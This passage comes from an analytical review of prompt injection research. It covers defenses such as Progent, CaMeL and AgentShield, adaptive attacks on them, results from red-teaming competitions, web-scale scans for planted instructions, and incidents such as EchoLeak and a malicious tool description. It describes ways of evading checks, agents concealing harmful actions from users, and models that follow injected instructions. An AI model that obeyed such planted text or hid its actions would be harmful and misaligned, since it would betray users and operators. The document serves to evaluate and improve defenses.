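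On AgentDyn, Li and colleagues found that Progent reduced GPT-4o's benign utility from 53.3% to 6.7%. They explain that the policy model assigns permissions poorly when there are many tools, and that its errors build up over long tasks until almost everything useful is blocked. Progent's configuration may also affect its results. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) ran Progent on AgentDyn with policy updates turned off, the released adapter's default, although Li and colleagues describe Progent as updating its policy during a task.

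### Attacks on the rules

Narisetty and colleagues adapted an attack to Progent and tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Their single template presents the malicious action as a routine, already authorized step, which is meant to get the policy writer to allow it. The table shows averages over three runs.

| | No defense | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
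|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| ASR, chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| ASR, office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up against the adaptive attack, but that attack was weaker than the static one. The researchers suspect that the disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. An attack that gets weaker when adapted is little help in estimating the worst case. The office results can't be used to judge Progent, because no attack worked there even without the defense. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of defense, and they describe their result as one small data point. Shi and colleagues had also tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, one of them automated, and found only marginal increases in ASR.

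*AutoDojo* used a search that rewrites each attack over six rounds, with only the attack's success or failure as feedback. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the search raised the ASR against the detector PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0%. It produced no such gain against Progent, where the ASR was 7.7%. The difference was greatest when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. For those requests, the search reached an ASR of 54.2% against PIGuard, while the ASR against Progent stayed at or below 11% for every type of request. Progent's policies for such requests often allow only tools that read, which prevents the agent from changing anything for either an attacker or the user.

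DRIFT relies partly on a model to judge whether instructions conflict with the task. On GPT-4o-mini, the search raised its ASR from a static 2.6% to 6.4%, which is still slightly below Progent's figure, and it more than doubled DRIFT's ASR on every model tested. According to *AutoDojo*, the search generally works better against defenses that use a model's judgment during the task. In the same tests, CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced benign utility the most on four of five models. The search ran for only six rounds, however, and neither Progent nor CaMeL has been tested against anything like the 800-query search that broke the detectors.

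### Guarding a known secret

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine configurations of a chatbot with three secrets in its instructions against an adaptive attacker. The attacker was the user, so the attacks were direct rather than hidden in outside content. A language model wrote ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, building on those that had come closest to succeeding, for a total of more than 20,000.

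Screening the user's input failed after 39 rounds, and security rules in the prompt failed after 49. Putting the rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277 rounds, although it had leaked a fragment of the instructions after 25. Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though the six runs of 5,000 it describes add up to 30,000.

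This result is close to circular, because the filter and the program that counts leaks both look for matching text. If the chatbot encodes a secret or spells it out letter by letter, both can miss it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also saw attackers learn about secrets from changes in how the model refused, which a text filter can't prevent. The zero therefore shows that the filter blocks exact copies, but information could still have leaked in other ways.

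The other defenses also did better in combination than the paper's conclusion suggests. With every defense except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10. Leaking a single secret scores 0.30, so no reply contained a complete secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a security testing company that the paper recommends.

Filtering secrets from an agent's output is also unusually easy, because the operator can list the secrets in advance. The operator can't list every wrong payment, since the right account for one bill is the wrong account for another.

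### Traps and approved lists

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) uses rules to detect an agent that an attacker has already hijacked. It adds fake tools that no legitimate task needs, plants fake credentials, and keeps lists of approved values such as account numbers and email domains. It raises an alarm when the agent uses a fake tool, a fake credential, or an unapproved value.

The AgentShield paper reports no evasions on commercial models in 1,728 adaptive attempts, but those attempts covered four models, and only 858 were on the two commercial ones. Of those 858 attacks, 43 succeeded, all against GPT-4o-mini, and AgentShield caught every one. GPT-5-mini resisted every attack, so its runs provide no evidence of how well AgentShield catches successful attacks. Even if the 43 successes were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as about 7%. AgentShield also missed 12 of 129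 successful attacks in the ordinary test on GPT-4o-mini, so the attacks designed to evade it were, if anything, easier to catch.

On the two open models, 7 of 41 successful attacks escaped detection. In some, the agent put spaces in an account number, so it no longer matched the list. In others, it put stolen credentials in a password field that the rules didn't monitor. Both gaps are easy to fix once found. An attack that sends private data to an approved contact with an approved tool is harder to detect, because no layer distinguishes it from normal use.

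### Which actions reach the check

Even a perfect rule cannot stop an action that bypasses it. In AgentDojo, an agent can act only by calling the tools provided, so a defense that checks tool calls can check every action. A coding agent on a real computer may also start background programs, open network connections or schedule jobs. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 such paths from an agent's decision to its effect, and eight arrangements of controls.

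One analysis classifies CaMeL and Progent, from documentation alone, as controls inside the agent's own process. By that analysis, a control there checks five of the 15 paths and sometimes a sixth. Five paths, including scheduled jobs and background programs, bypass every control outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A control in the kernel may be able to monitor nearly everything, but the file names and network addresses it receives don't show which tool call they belong to.

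Toyoda and colleagues tested these predictions with 15 fixed actions covering four of the paths, and derived the rest. A policy engine inside the agent's process checked every tool call, but direct file writes and network connections bypassed it. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, missed eight of the 15 actions, including all seven tool calls, because it monitors only some kinds of event. The tests did not include CaMeL or Progent. An action counted as checked if the control examined it, whether or not the control made the right decision.

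Suppose a share u of attempted harmful actions takes an unchecked path, and the policy allows a share a of the rest. Then

share of harmful actions that get through = u + (1 − u) × a.

In AgentDojo, no harmful action can bypass a defense that checks every tool call. If a defense allows 1% of the harmful actions it checks, and 10% of all harmful actions take a path it doesn't check, 10.9% get through in total. An attacker who knows of an unchecked path and can make the agent use it will choose it every time.

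### What to measure and what to argue

The limited evidence suggests that scores for rule-based defenses hold up better when attackers change their wording. Utility scores transfer badly to tasks that need replanning. A benchmark can measure how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it has to ask for approval, and which harmful actions the policies allow or never check. Operators need to measure these with their own tools and tasks, because policies written for one setting may not fit another. *Evolution Under Fire* left CaMeL out of one comparison because CaMeL's interpreter and benchmark-specific policies couldn't be faithfully reproduced there.

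Failed attacks, however many, cannot prove that hidden text is unable to add a step to a plan, or that permissions never grow without approval. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a 0% success rate against both CaMeL and the filter that Bhagwatkar and colleagues built, but the researchers tried their stronger attacks only on the filter. CaMeL's design gives reason to expect it to do better, and engineers can inspect that design by reading the interpreter and the policies. Testing can expose a bug in either, but the guarantee also depends on the labels being correct, the policies matching what the user wants and every important action passing through the check. Any of these conditions can fail in a new deployment.

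## What human red-teaming competitions add

In a red-teaming competition, people try to break an AI system with its operator's permission, often for prize money. They find out what worked, change their attack and try again, as a real attacker would. But the organizers still choose the system, the malicious goal, where the attacker's text appears and the rule for winning. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* criticizes static benchmarks for using predefined behaviors and attacks that don't adapt. Competitors do adapt their attacks, but the behaviors they try to cause are still predefined. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* treats competitions as a bridge between fixed tests and real adversaries.

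The security company Gray Swan has run two large competitions in which people attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts, and at least once against every model in every scenario. Gray Swan reports success rates between 1.47% and 6.49% for individual models.

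Some participants attacked by typing into the chat as the user, and others hid instructions in content the agent read. Hidden instructions had an average attack success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Both averages are above the overall success rate of 3.4%, so they can't be shares of all attempts, but they suggest that hidden instructions worked much better.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

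Gray Swan's second competition covered only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

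Those rates depend on whether all attempts are counted or only those submitted for judging. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, and they submitted only 67,634. The overall success rate is 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission.

In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In one email scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. The participant writes part of a marketing email that the assistant will read, and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

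Most scenarios had two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded the agent's final reply, which passed only if it gave the user no sign of the attack. Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because users tend to read only the final reply, not the long log of what the agent did.

An attack that empties a bank account therefore counts as a failure if the agent mentions the transfer afterward. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% attack success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed the action in 23.7% of cases, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Disclosure helps if the user can still cancel the payment, but for an operator worried about irreversible damage, the 16% and 2% rates of harmful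 action matter more.

### In what sense the results are an upper bound

Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger and which tools the agent had used so far. A stranger sending an email would rarely know any of this. The organizers also asked companies to turn off their usual filters, and disabled extended reasoning on most models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

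That is a reasonable description of the participants' advantages, but a skilled attacker could succeed more than 0.5% of the time, because that figure averages finished attacks with the failed drafts that led to them. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models each had originally broken, at least half worked again, so someone who already has a working attack on Opus 4.5 has much better odds than 1 in 200. The rules also limited participants to one piece of text and one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several messages.

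### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them against all the models that could process them. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest model to break in the live competition, but its rate here was 45%, lower than the rates for Qwen and one of Amazon's models. The rate for Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, was 16%.

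The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen worked on Opus. The researchers conclude that attacks able to defeat a robust model exploit deeper weaknesses that many models share.

Part of the difference may come from the scenarios. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and those 13 may be easy to attack on any model. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would show how much of the transfer comes from the attacks themselves.

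A collection of successful human attacks can still be too weak to test a strong model. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from successes against Opus, so the 2.5% attack success rate against Opus mostly reflects attacks that had only needed to beat weaker models.

Some attacks needed almost no adjustment between tasks. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a similar result from AgentBeats Security Arena, a competition presented at a 2026 workshop. Many of the competition's 1,433 winning attacks were not specific to one kind of work, so a company that tests its support bot and expense approver separately may find the same weakness in both.

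### How a low rate adds up

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 39% over 100 attacks and 92% over 500. These totals include only attacks, not everything the agent reads. Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but most of those will be harmless.

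Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, for an average of 0.5%. In a scenario chosen at random, 100 attempts would have about a 10% chance of at least one success, not the 39% expected if every attempt independently had a 0.5% chance. An attacker who knew which scenario was weak would have a 99% chance by making all 100 attempts there.

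The Arena results show this kind of variation. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and every scenario received the same number of attempts, they would have broken the model in about 80% of scenarios, but they broke it in 35%. Effort was not equal, and people may have given up early on the hardest scenarios, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much the scenarios varied.

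Attackers also learn what works and reuse it, so their chances can rise from one attempt to the next. Zou and colleagues warn that the 2025 rate for OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model was added to that competition late, presumably after participants had found good attacks. In the Arena, successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered widely reusable templates.

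The outcomes of attempts on different victims can be related too. If an attacker sends the same email to 100 users of the same assistant, it may succeed on most of them or fail on nearly all, depending on how good the attack is. The average number of victims could be the same as with 100 independent attacks, but large incidents would be more likely.

### Named defenses on an email assistant

The Arena's organizers had turned filters off, so its results give little evidence about added guardrails. LLMail-Inject, the email contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran between December 2024 and April 2025, tested several. Prompt Shield is a Microsoft text classifier. TaskTracker compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside content to detect whether its task has changed. The LLM judge is a language model prompted to flag injections. The contest also included Spotlighting, which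 marks outside text.

The organizers reported a team success rate, the share of teams attempting a level who eventually solved it. The table gives this rate for a level in which the attacker had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The third column is an average over all levels and both models in the first phase, and includes only teams that eventually succeeded. For the last column, the organizers reran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool.

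| Defense | Teams that got through | Average submissions before first success | Attacks caught on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported | not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | 16.6% | not reported | 99.8% (detectors only) |

Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded from start to finish, yet most teams that tried the Prompt Shield level got past the defense. Similarly, the LLM judge caught 99.4% of attacks on replay, but nearly a third of the teams beat it in the contest. Many of the replayed attacks had been written for other defenses, so they tested the judge only as static attacks would.

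Wording that gets past a detector seems to be less effective at controlling the agent. Among emails that the detectors flagged, 19% made the agent call its email tool, compared with 4% of those they didn't flag.

Unlike Gray Swan, these organizers also let the defenders adapt. For a second phase, they updated the detectors, added defensive instructions and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. In that phase, nobody solved a GPT-4o-mini level protected by all the defenses. This is better evidence for combining defenses than most of the automated studies provide, because participants knew which defenses they faced and tried to beat the whole set.

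This evidence is still limited because participants could not see the assistant's replies, and the organizers made so many changes at once that they can't tell which one helped. The organizers set each detector to flag less than 5% of harmless text, but false alarms add up when an email has to pass several detectors.

### One model with many scores

Researchers have run nearly every kind of test on Meta SecAlign 70B, the model trained to resist prompt injection, so its results are a useful check on how well one score predicts another. The table combines results from its developers in *Meta-SecAlign*, Abdelnabi and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and the 800-query search by Nasr and colleagues. AlpacaFarm consists of ordinary writing and question-answering tasks without tools.

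| Test | Attack | What the rate counts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | Fixed | Test cases | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, developers' test | Fixed | Test cases | 1.9% |
| AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues' test | Fixed | Test cases | 5% |
| AgentDojo, 40 rewritten cases | Fixed, with less familiar content | Test cases | 17.5% |
| LLMail-Inject | Human attacks replayed without changes | Attacks | 32% |
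| AlpacaFarm | Adapted using gradients | Test cases | 47.1% |
| AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues' test | Adapted over up to 800 queries | Test cases | 96% |

The model also competed in the Arena, where its ASR can't have exceeded Gemini's 8.5% per attempt. This is compatible with the 96% figure because the median successful attack in the automated search took 37 queries, which corresponds to a success rate of about 2% per query if the chance stays constant. Arena participants supplied 217 successful attacks on this model to the later collection, with no more than nine per scenario, so they must have broken it in at least 25 of the 33 scenarios that don't require images.

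The Arena paper calls the model SecAlign-70B, a name that *Meta-SecAlign* uses for a version trained with an older method. The competition probably used the newer model, which Meta has released, but the name leaves some doubt.

Static scores did rank some models correctly. The next table compares three models on two static benchmarks and on the replayed emails. SEP tests whether a model can keep its instructions separate from the text it processes.

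| Model | AgentDojo | SEP | LLMail-Inject, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 52.6% | 22.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 1.9% | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 37.4% | 58.0% |

AgentDojo ranks the models in the same order as the human attacks do, although its attack success rates are far too low. Results from the Arena and AgentDojo also match on the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Arena, GPT-5 was one of the more robust models and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest, and Nasr and colleagues had measured a 30% success rate for static attacks on Gemini. A buyer relying on SEP would have ranked GPT-5 last of the three.

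Even AgentDojo's ranking is unreliable for models with similar scores. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, static attacks succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini and 5% against Meta SecAlign, but the replayed emails succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 Mini and 32% against Meta SecAlign. However, participants wrote those emails to attack GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, so the emails may work unusually well on other OpenAI models, such as GPT-5 Mini.

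### Results from newer models

AI companies now publish some prompt injection results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Several give the rate for one attempt and for many, which lets readers check the independence formula. The table's figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

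| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

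Repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts, as expected if almost all attacks fail on certain cases. For Opus 5, the gap is small enough that rounding could explain most of it.

Success rates from these tests aren't directly comparable. Opus 4.5 has an attack success rate of 4.7% here and 0.5% in the Arena, because this test used attacks already known to be strong, while the Arena counted every attempt. The agent's setting can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while in a graphical interface a run of 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time even with safeguards.

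The rates on the IPI benchmark show real progress between Claude models, but comparisons across tests are less clear. For example, two tests ranked the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in opposite orders. On the IPI benchmark, Sol was the most robust, with a 20.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. In OpenAI's own tests of attacks in outside content, Luna had the lowest average rate at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The differences in OpenAI's results are small and may be noise, but a customer couldn't tell from these two tests whether Sol or Luna is more robust.

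Training on the collected attacks may also affect these scores. Anthropic says in its Mythos 5 system card that the model had the best result so far on an external prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, probably the same IPI benchmark. Gray Swan gives companies that helped with the Arena the attacks on their own models and on open models, which make up about 48% of the 2,679 collected attacks for Anthropic and 46% for OpenAI. Dziemian (2026) says in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that Gray Swan holds back the rest to protect the benchmark and plans new competitions every quarter. New attacks will better test whether training on the old ones helps against attacks in general. The models are also changing quickly. Anthropic has since released Fable and Mythos 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

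In a smaller contest, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email a working AI assistant and make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6 and was instructed never to reveal credentials or follow commands in emails. The programmer Simon Willison reports on his blog that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and all failed, which he calls surprising (Willison, 2026). This seems to conflict with the Arena's results, since at a 0.5% success rate about 30 attempts should have worked. But the contest tested only one assistant guarding one known secret, and in the Arena the previous version of Opus withstood the attacks in 24 of 37 scenarios.

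## What attacks on deployed agents look like

Contestants attack with the organizers' permission and know exactly what counts as a win. Researchers studying attacks that people plant without permission have mostly searched the public web, because anyone can read a web page, while an attacker's email may reach only one inbox.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) scanned about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covers 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, drawn from earlier research and industry reports and expanded with synonyms. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted through them. Of 27,860 matches in the archive,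 12,075 were instructions meant for an AI system.

The paper's headline total is higher, at 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, because it includes another 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers queried these engines specifically for the same kinds of phrase, so the results can't show how common injections are. The archive gives a better idea, with injections on 9,676 of its 1.2 billion pages, or about 1 in 124,000.

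Most of the injections are copies. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the injections. The most common template, which tells the AI system to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Many injections are also old. Among the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

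About 70% of the injections are in parts of a server's response that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (technical information the server sends with the page). Just over half of all the injections are in headers. The other 30% are in ordinary page elements, but when the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 of the 4,608 injections. Another 2,703 were hidden by tricks such as tiny or background-colored text, and most of the rest had disappeared.

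The sites' own operators wrote 81% of the injections in the archive. People who supply content such as job advertisements wrote 18%, and people commenting on forums, blogs and social media wrote 2%. The attacker in the WASP benchmark, an ordinary user who posts on someone else's site, belongs to this last group.

### What the planted text asks for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by aim. The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several aims.

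| Aim | Injections | Share | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | Produce random or endless text |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% | Don't train on this page |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | Include a telltale word in the answer |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | Drop the task and do something else |
| Improve a reputation or ranking | 1,521 | 10% | Write only a positive review |
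| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | Reveal hidden instructions |

This mix is very different from the one in agent benchmarks, where attackers usually want to steal data, send money or take over an account. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections are attempts to steal data. Another 157, counted under disruption, contain destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. Many of the rest seem to come from site owners who don't want machines to read their pages. These count as prompt injections because a user who asked for a summary gets nonsense instead, but few operators would buy a guardrail mainly to stop them.

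Data-stealing and destructive prompts are rarer but may still matter more. According to Khodayari and colleagues, they are mainly aimed at customer-support agents, which may have access to user records and internal systems. By comparison, a web crawler that obeys a disruptive prompt spoils one summary.

### How often models comply

The researchers also tested whether these injections work. They took 100 distinct prompts from their collection, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read every response to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of writing the summary.

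| Format in which the model received the page | Runs in which it complied | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Compliance with the malicious instructions was highest when small models received plain text, at 8% (about 24 of 300 runs). Across all four formats, small models complied 4.2% of the time, large open models 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed models 0.6%. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

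Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is riskier because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, such as the code that makes it invisible. They also attribute part of the low compliance on HTML and raw responses to errors, since some pages were too long for the models to process. Excluding the failed runs would raise those rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so errors explain little of the gap unless the failed runs were also the most likely to comply, which is possible because small models failed most often.

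The format also affects compliance because only the raw response includes headers, so a model given another format would never see an injection in a header. Some of the low compliance rates may therefore reflect injections that never reached the model. Keeping an injection from the model would protect a deployed agent as well as resistance would, but it isn't evidence that the model can resist one.

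The two parts of the study can be combined into a rough estimate. An agent that read pages at random and obeyed 8% of the injections it met would obey one about every 1.5 million pages. But real agents don't choose pages at random. Although injections are generally rarer on the most popular sites, job boards and shopping sites have elevated rates even near the top of the rankings, and people do send agents to those sites.

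The 8% isn't a real-world rate either, because the test gave each distinct prompt equal weight, whether it appeared on one page or thousands. The models also only wrote summaries, so the test couldn't measure whether an agent would finish the attacker's task. Evtimov and colleagues found that agents in WASP were often diverted without finishing it.

### Pranks, experiments and scams

Google searched several editions of Common Crawl for well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and then had people check the results. Most of what it found was harmless pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete files, but Google judged that most of these came from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Google did not find significant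 use of the more advanced data-stealing attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

Google reports that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute counts, so the increase could be dozens of pages or thousands. Part of the rise could also come from changes in which pages the archive covered. Both studies found that most injections are crude, but both rely on Common Crawl, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples.

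Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached the more alarming conclusion in March 2026 that criminals are already using these attacks. Its report, *Fooling AI Agents*, describes twelve cases from the company's own monitoring and 22 techniques for hiding or wording the injected text. The most common aim was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%).

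In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Their disguises included invisible text, lookalike letters, several languages and code that assembled the instruction only after the page had loaded. The scammer needed only one attempt to work. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an AI ad reviewer in real use.

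Other cases are harder to interpret. Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. A personal website with a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if the site's owner wrote it as a joke. Google found similar text and attributed most of it to pranks or experiments. Both can be right, since a prank can delete a real database if an agent has permission to do so. But the share of "critical" cases doesn't measure how many criminals are attacking agents. Unit 42 also promotes Palo Alto Networks' security products in the report.

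The security company Forcepoint found a smaller set of similar cases. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across domains as a sign of organized tools. The reuse that Khodayari and colleagues found fits this interpretation, but it could also come from people copying jokes from one another.

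More recent reports suggest that attacks are increasing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect injections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. These detections may include false alarms. If attacks are rare, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts could account for almost all of that figure, and a change to the detector could account for the rise.

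### Searching for known phrases finds known attacks

All these web searches rely at least partly on recognizing familiar wording. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists four trigger phrases behind its detections. Khodayari and colleagues used thousands, but most were variations on patterns researchers had already described. They call their count a lower bound and note that it can miss disguised text, other languages and instructions inside images.

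The search affects the apparent mix of attacks as well as the total. Suppose the web contains 10,000 injections with standard wording and 500 with new wording, and a search finds 90% of the first group and 2% of the second:

| Invented example | On the web | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| New wording | 500 | 10 |
| Share with new wording | 4.8% | 0.1% |

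The search makes new attacks look about 40 times rarer than they are. This affects two of the web study's findings, that 54 templates account for 95% of injections and that 99% of injections are direct instructions to the model to abandon its task. Such instructions made up a large part of the search terms. The revised paper therefore limits both findings to the injections the researchers collected.

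Khodayari and colleagues recommend that defenders target the common templates first. That should stop most of the injections in their collection. But they found those injections by searching for certain phrases, so a detector built from the same phrases would score well on the collection and would probably miss the attacks that the search missed.

Even a perfect text search would miss attacks that never appear on a public page. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including private email, shared documents and company chat. An attacker who wants one finance department's agent to pay a false invoice has no reason to publish the instruction where a crawler can find it.

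A case from December 2026 shows how narrowly a sender can target such text. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer was running ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool when some responses included instructions for AI agents to provide the computer's login name and network address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The developer got this text only when requests carried the official tool's exact label. Requests with a slightly altered label got normal errors, so a web crawler would not have found the text. Another forum user could not reproduce the behavior.

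Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text and described it as a measure against suspected automated abuse. It said it would no longer deliver such measures in the form of prompts. The developer's agent sent none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. The company has not said whether it received any.

In this case, the company that runs the service sent the instructions. Most benchmarks put malicious text in something a stranger wrote and assume the tool itself is trustworthy. A defense that trusts responses from an approved service might have let these instructions through, because the connection really was to Alibaba Cloud.

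### Demonstrations and crimes

Many of the best-known attacks on agents are demonstrations by researchers. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A single email could make the assistant leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

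In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. According to SmarterArticles, a tool advertised as providing a random fact each day could later change its description to make the agent send a user's WhatsApp history to a stranger. The agent used a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved, so asking for approval of new tools would not have prevented the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

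These demonstrations are good evidence about the worst case. EchoLeak shows that an attack could get past a detector in a widely used product, not just in a simulated office. But a demonstration is one success that somebody worked to achieve, often after many unpublished failures. It can't show how often criminals try the same attack, and the vendor may fix the flaw before any of them try it.

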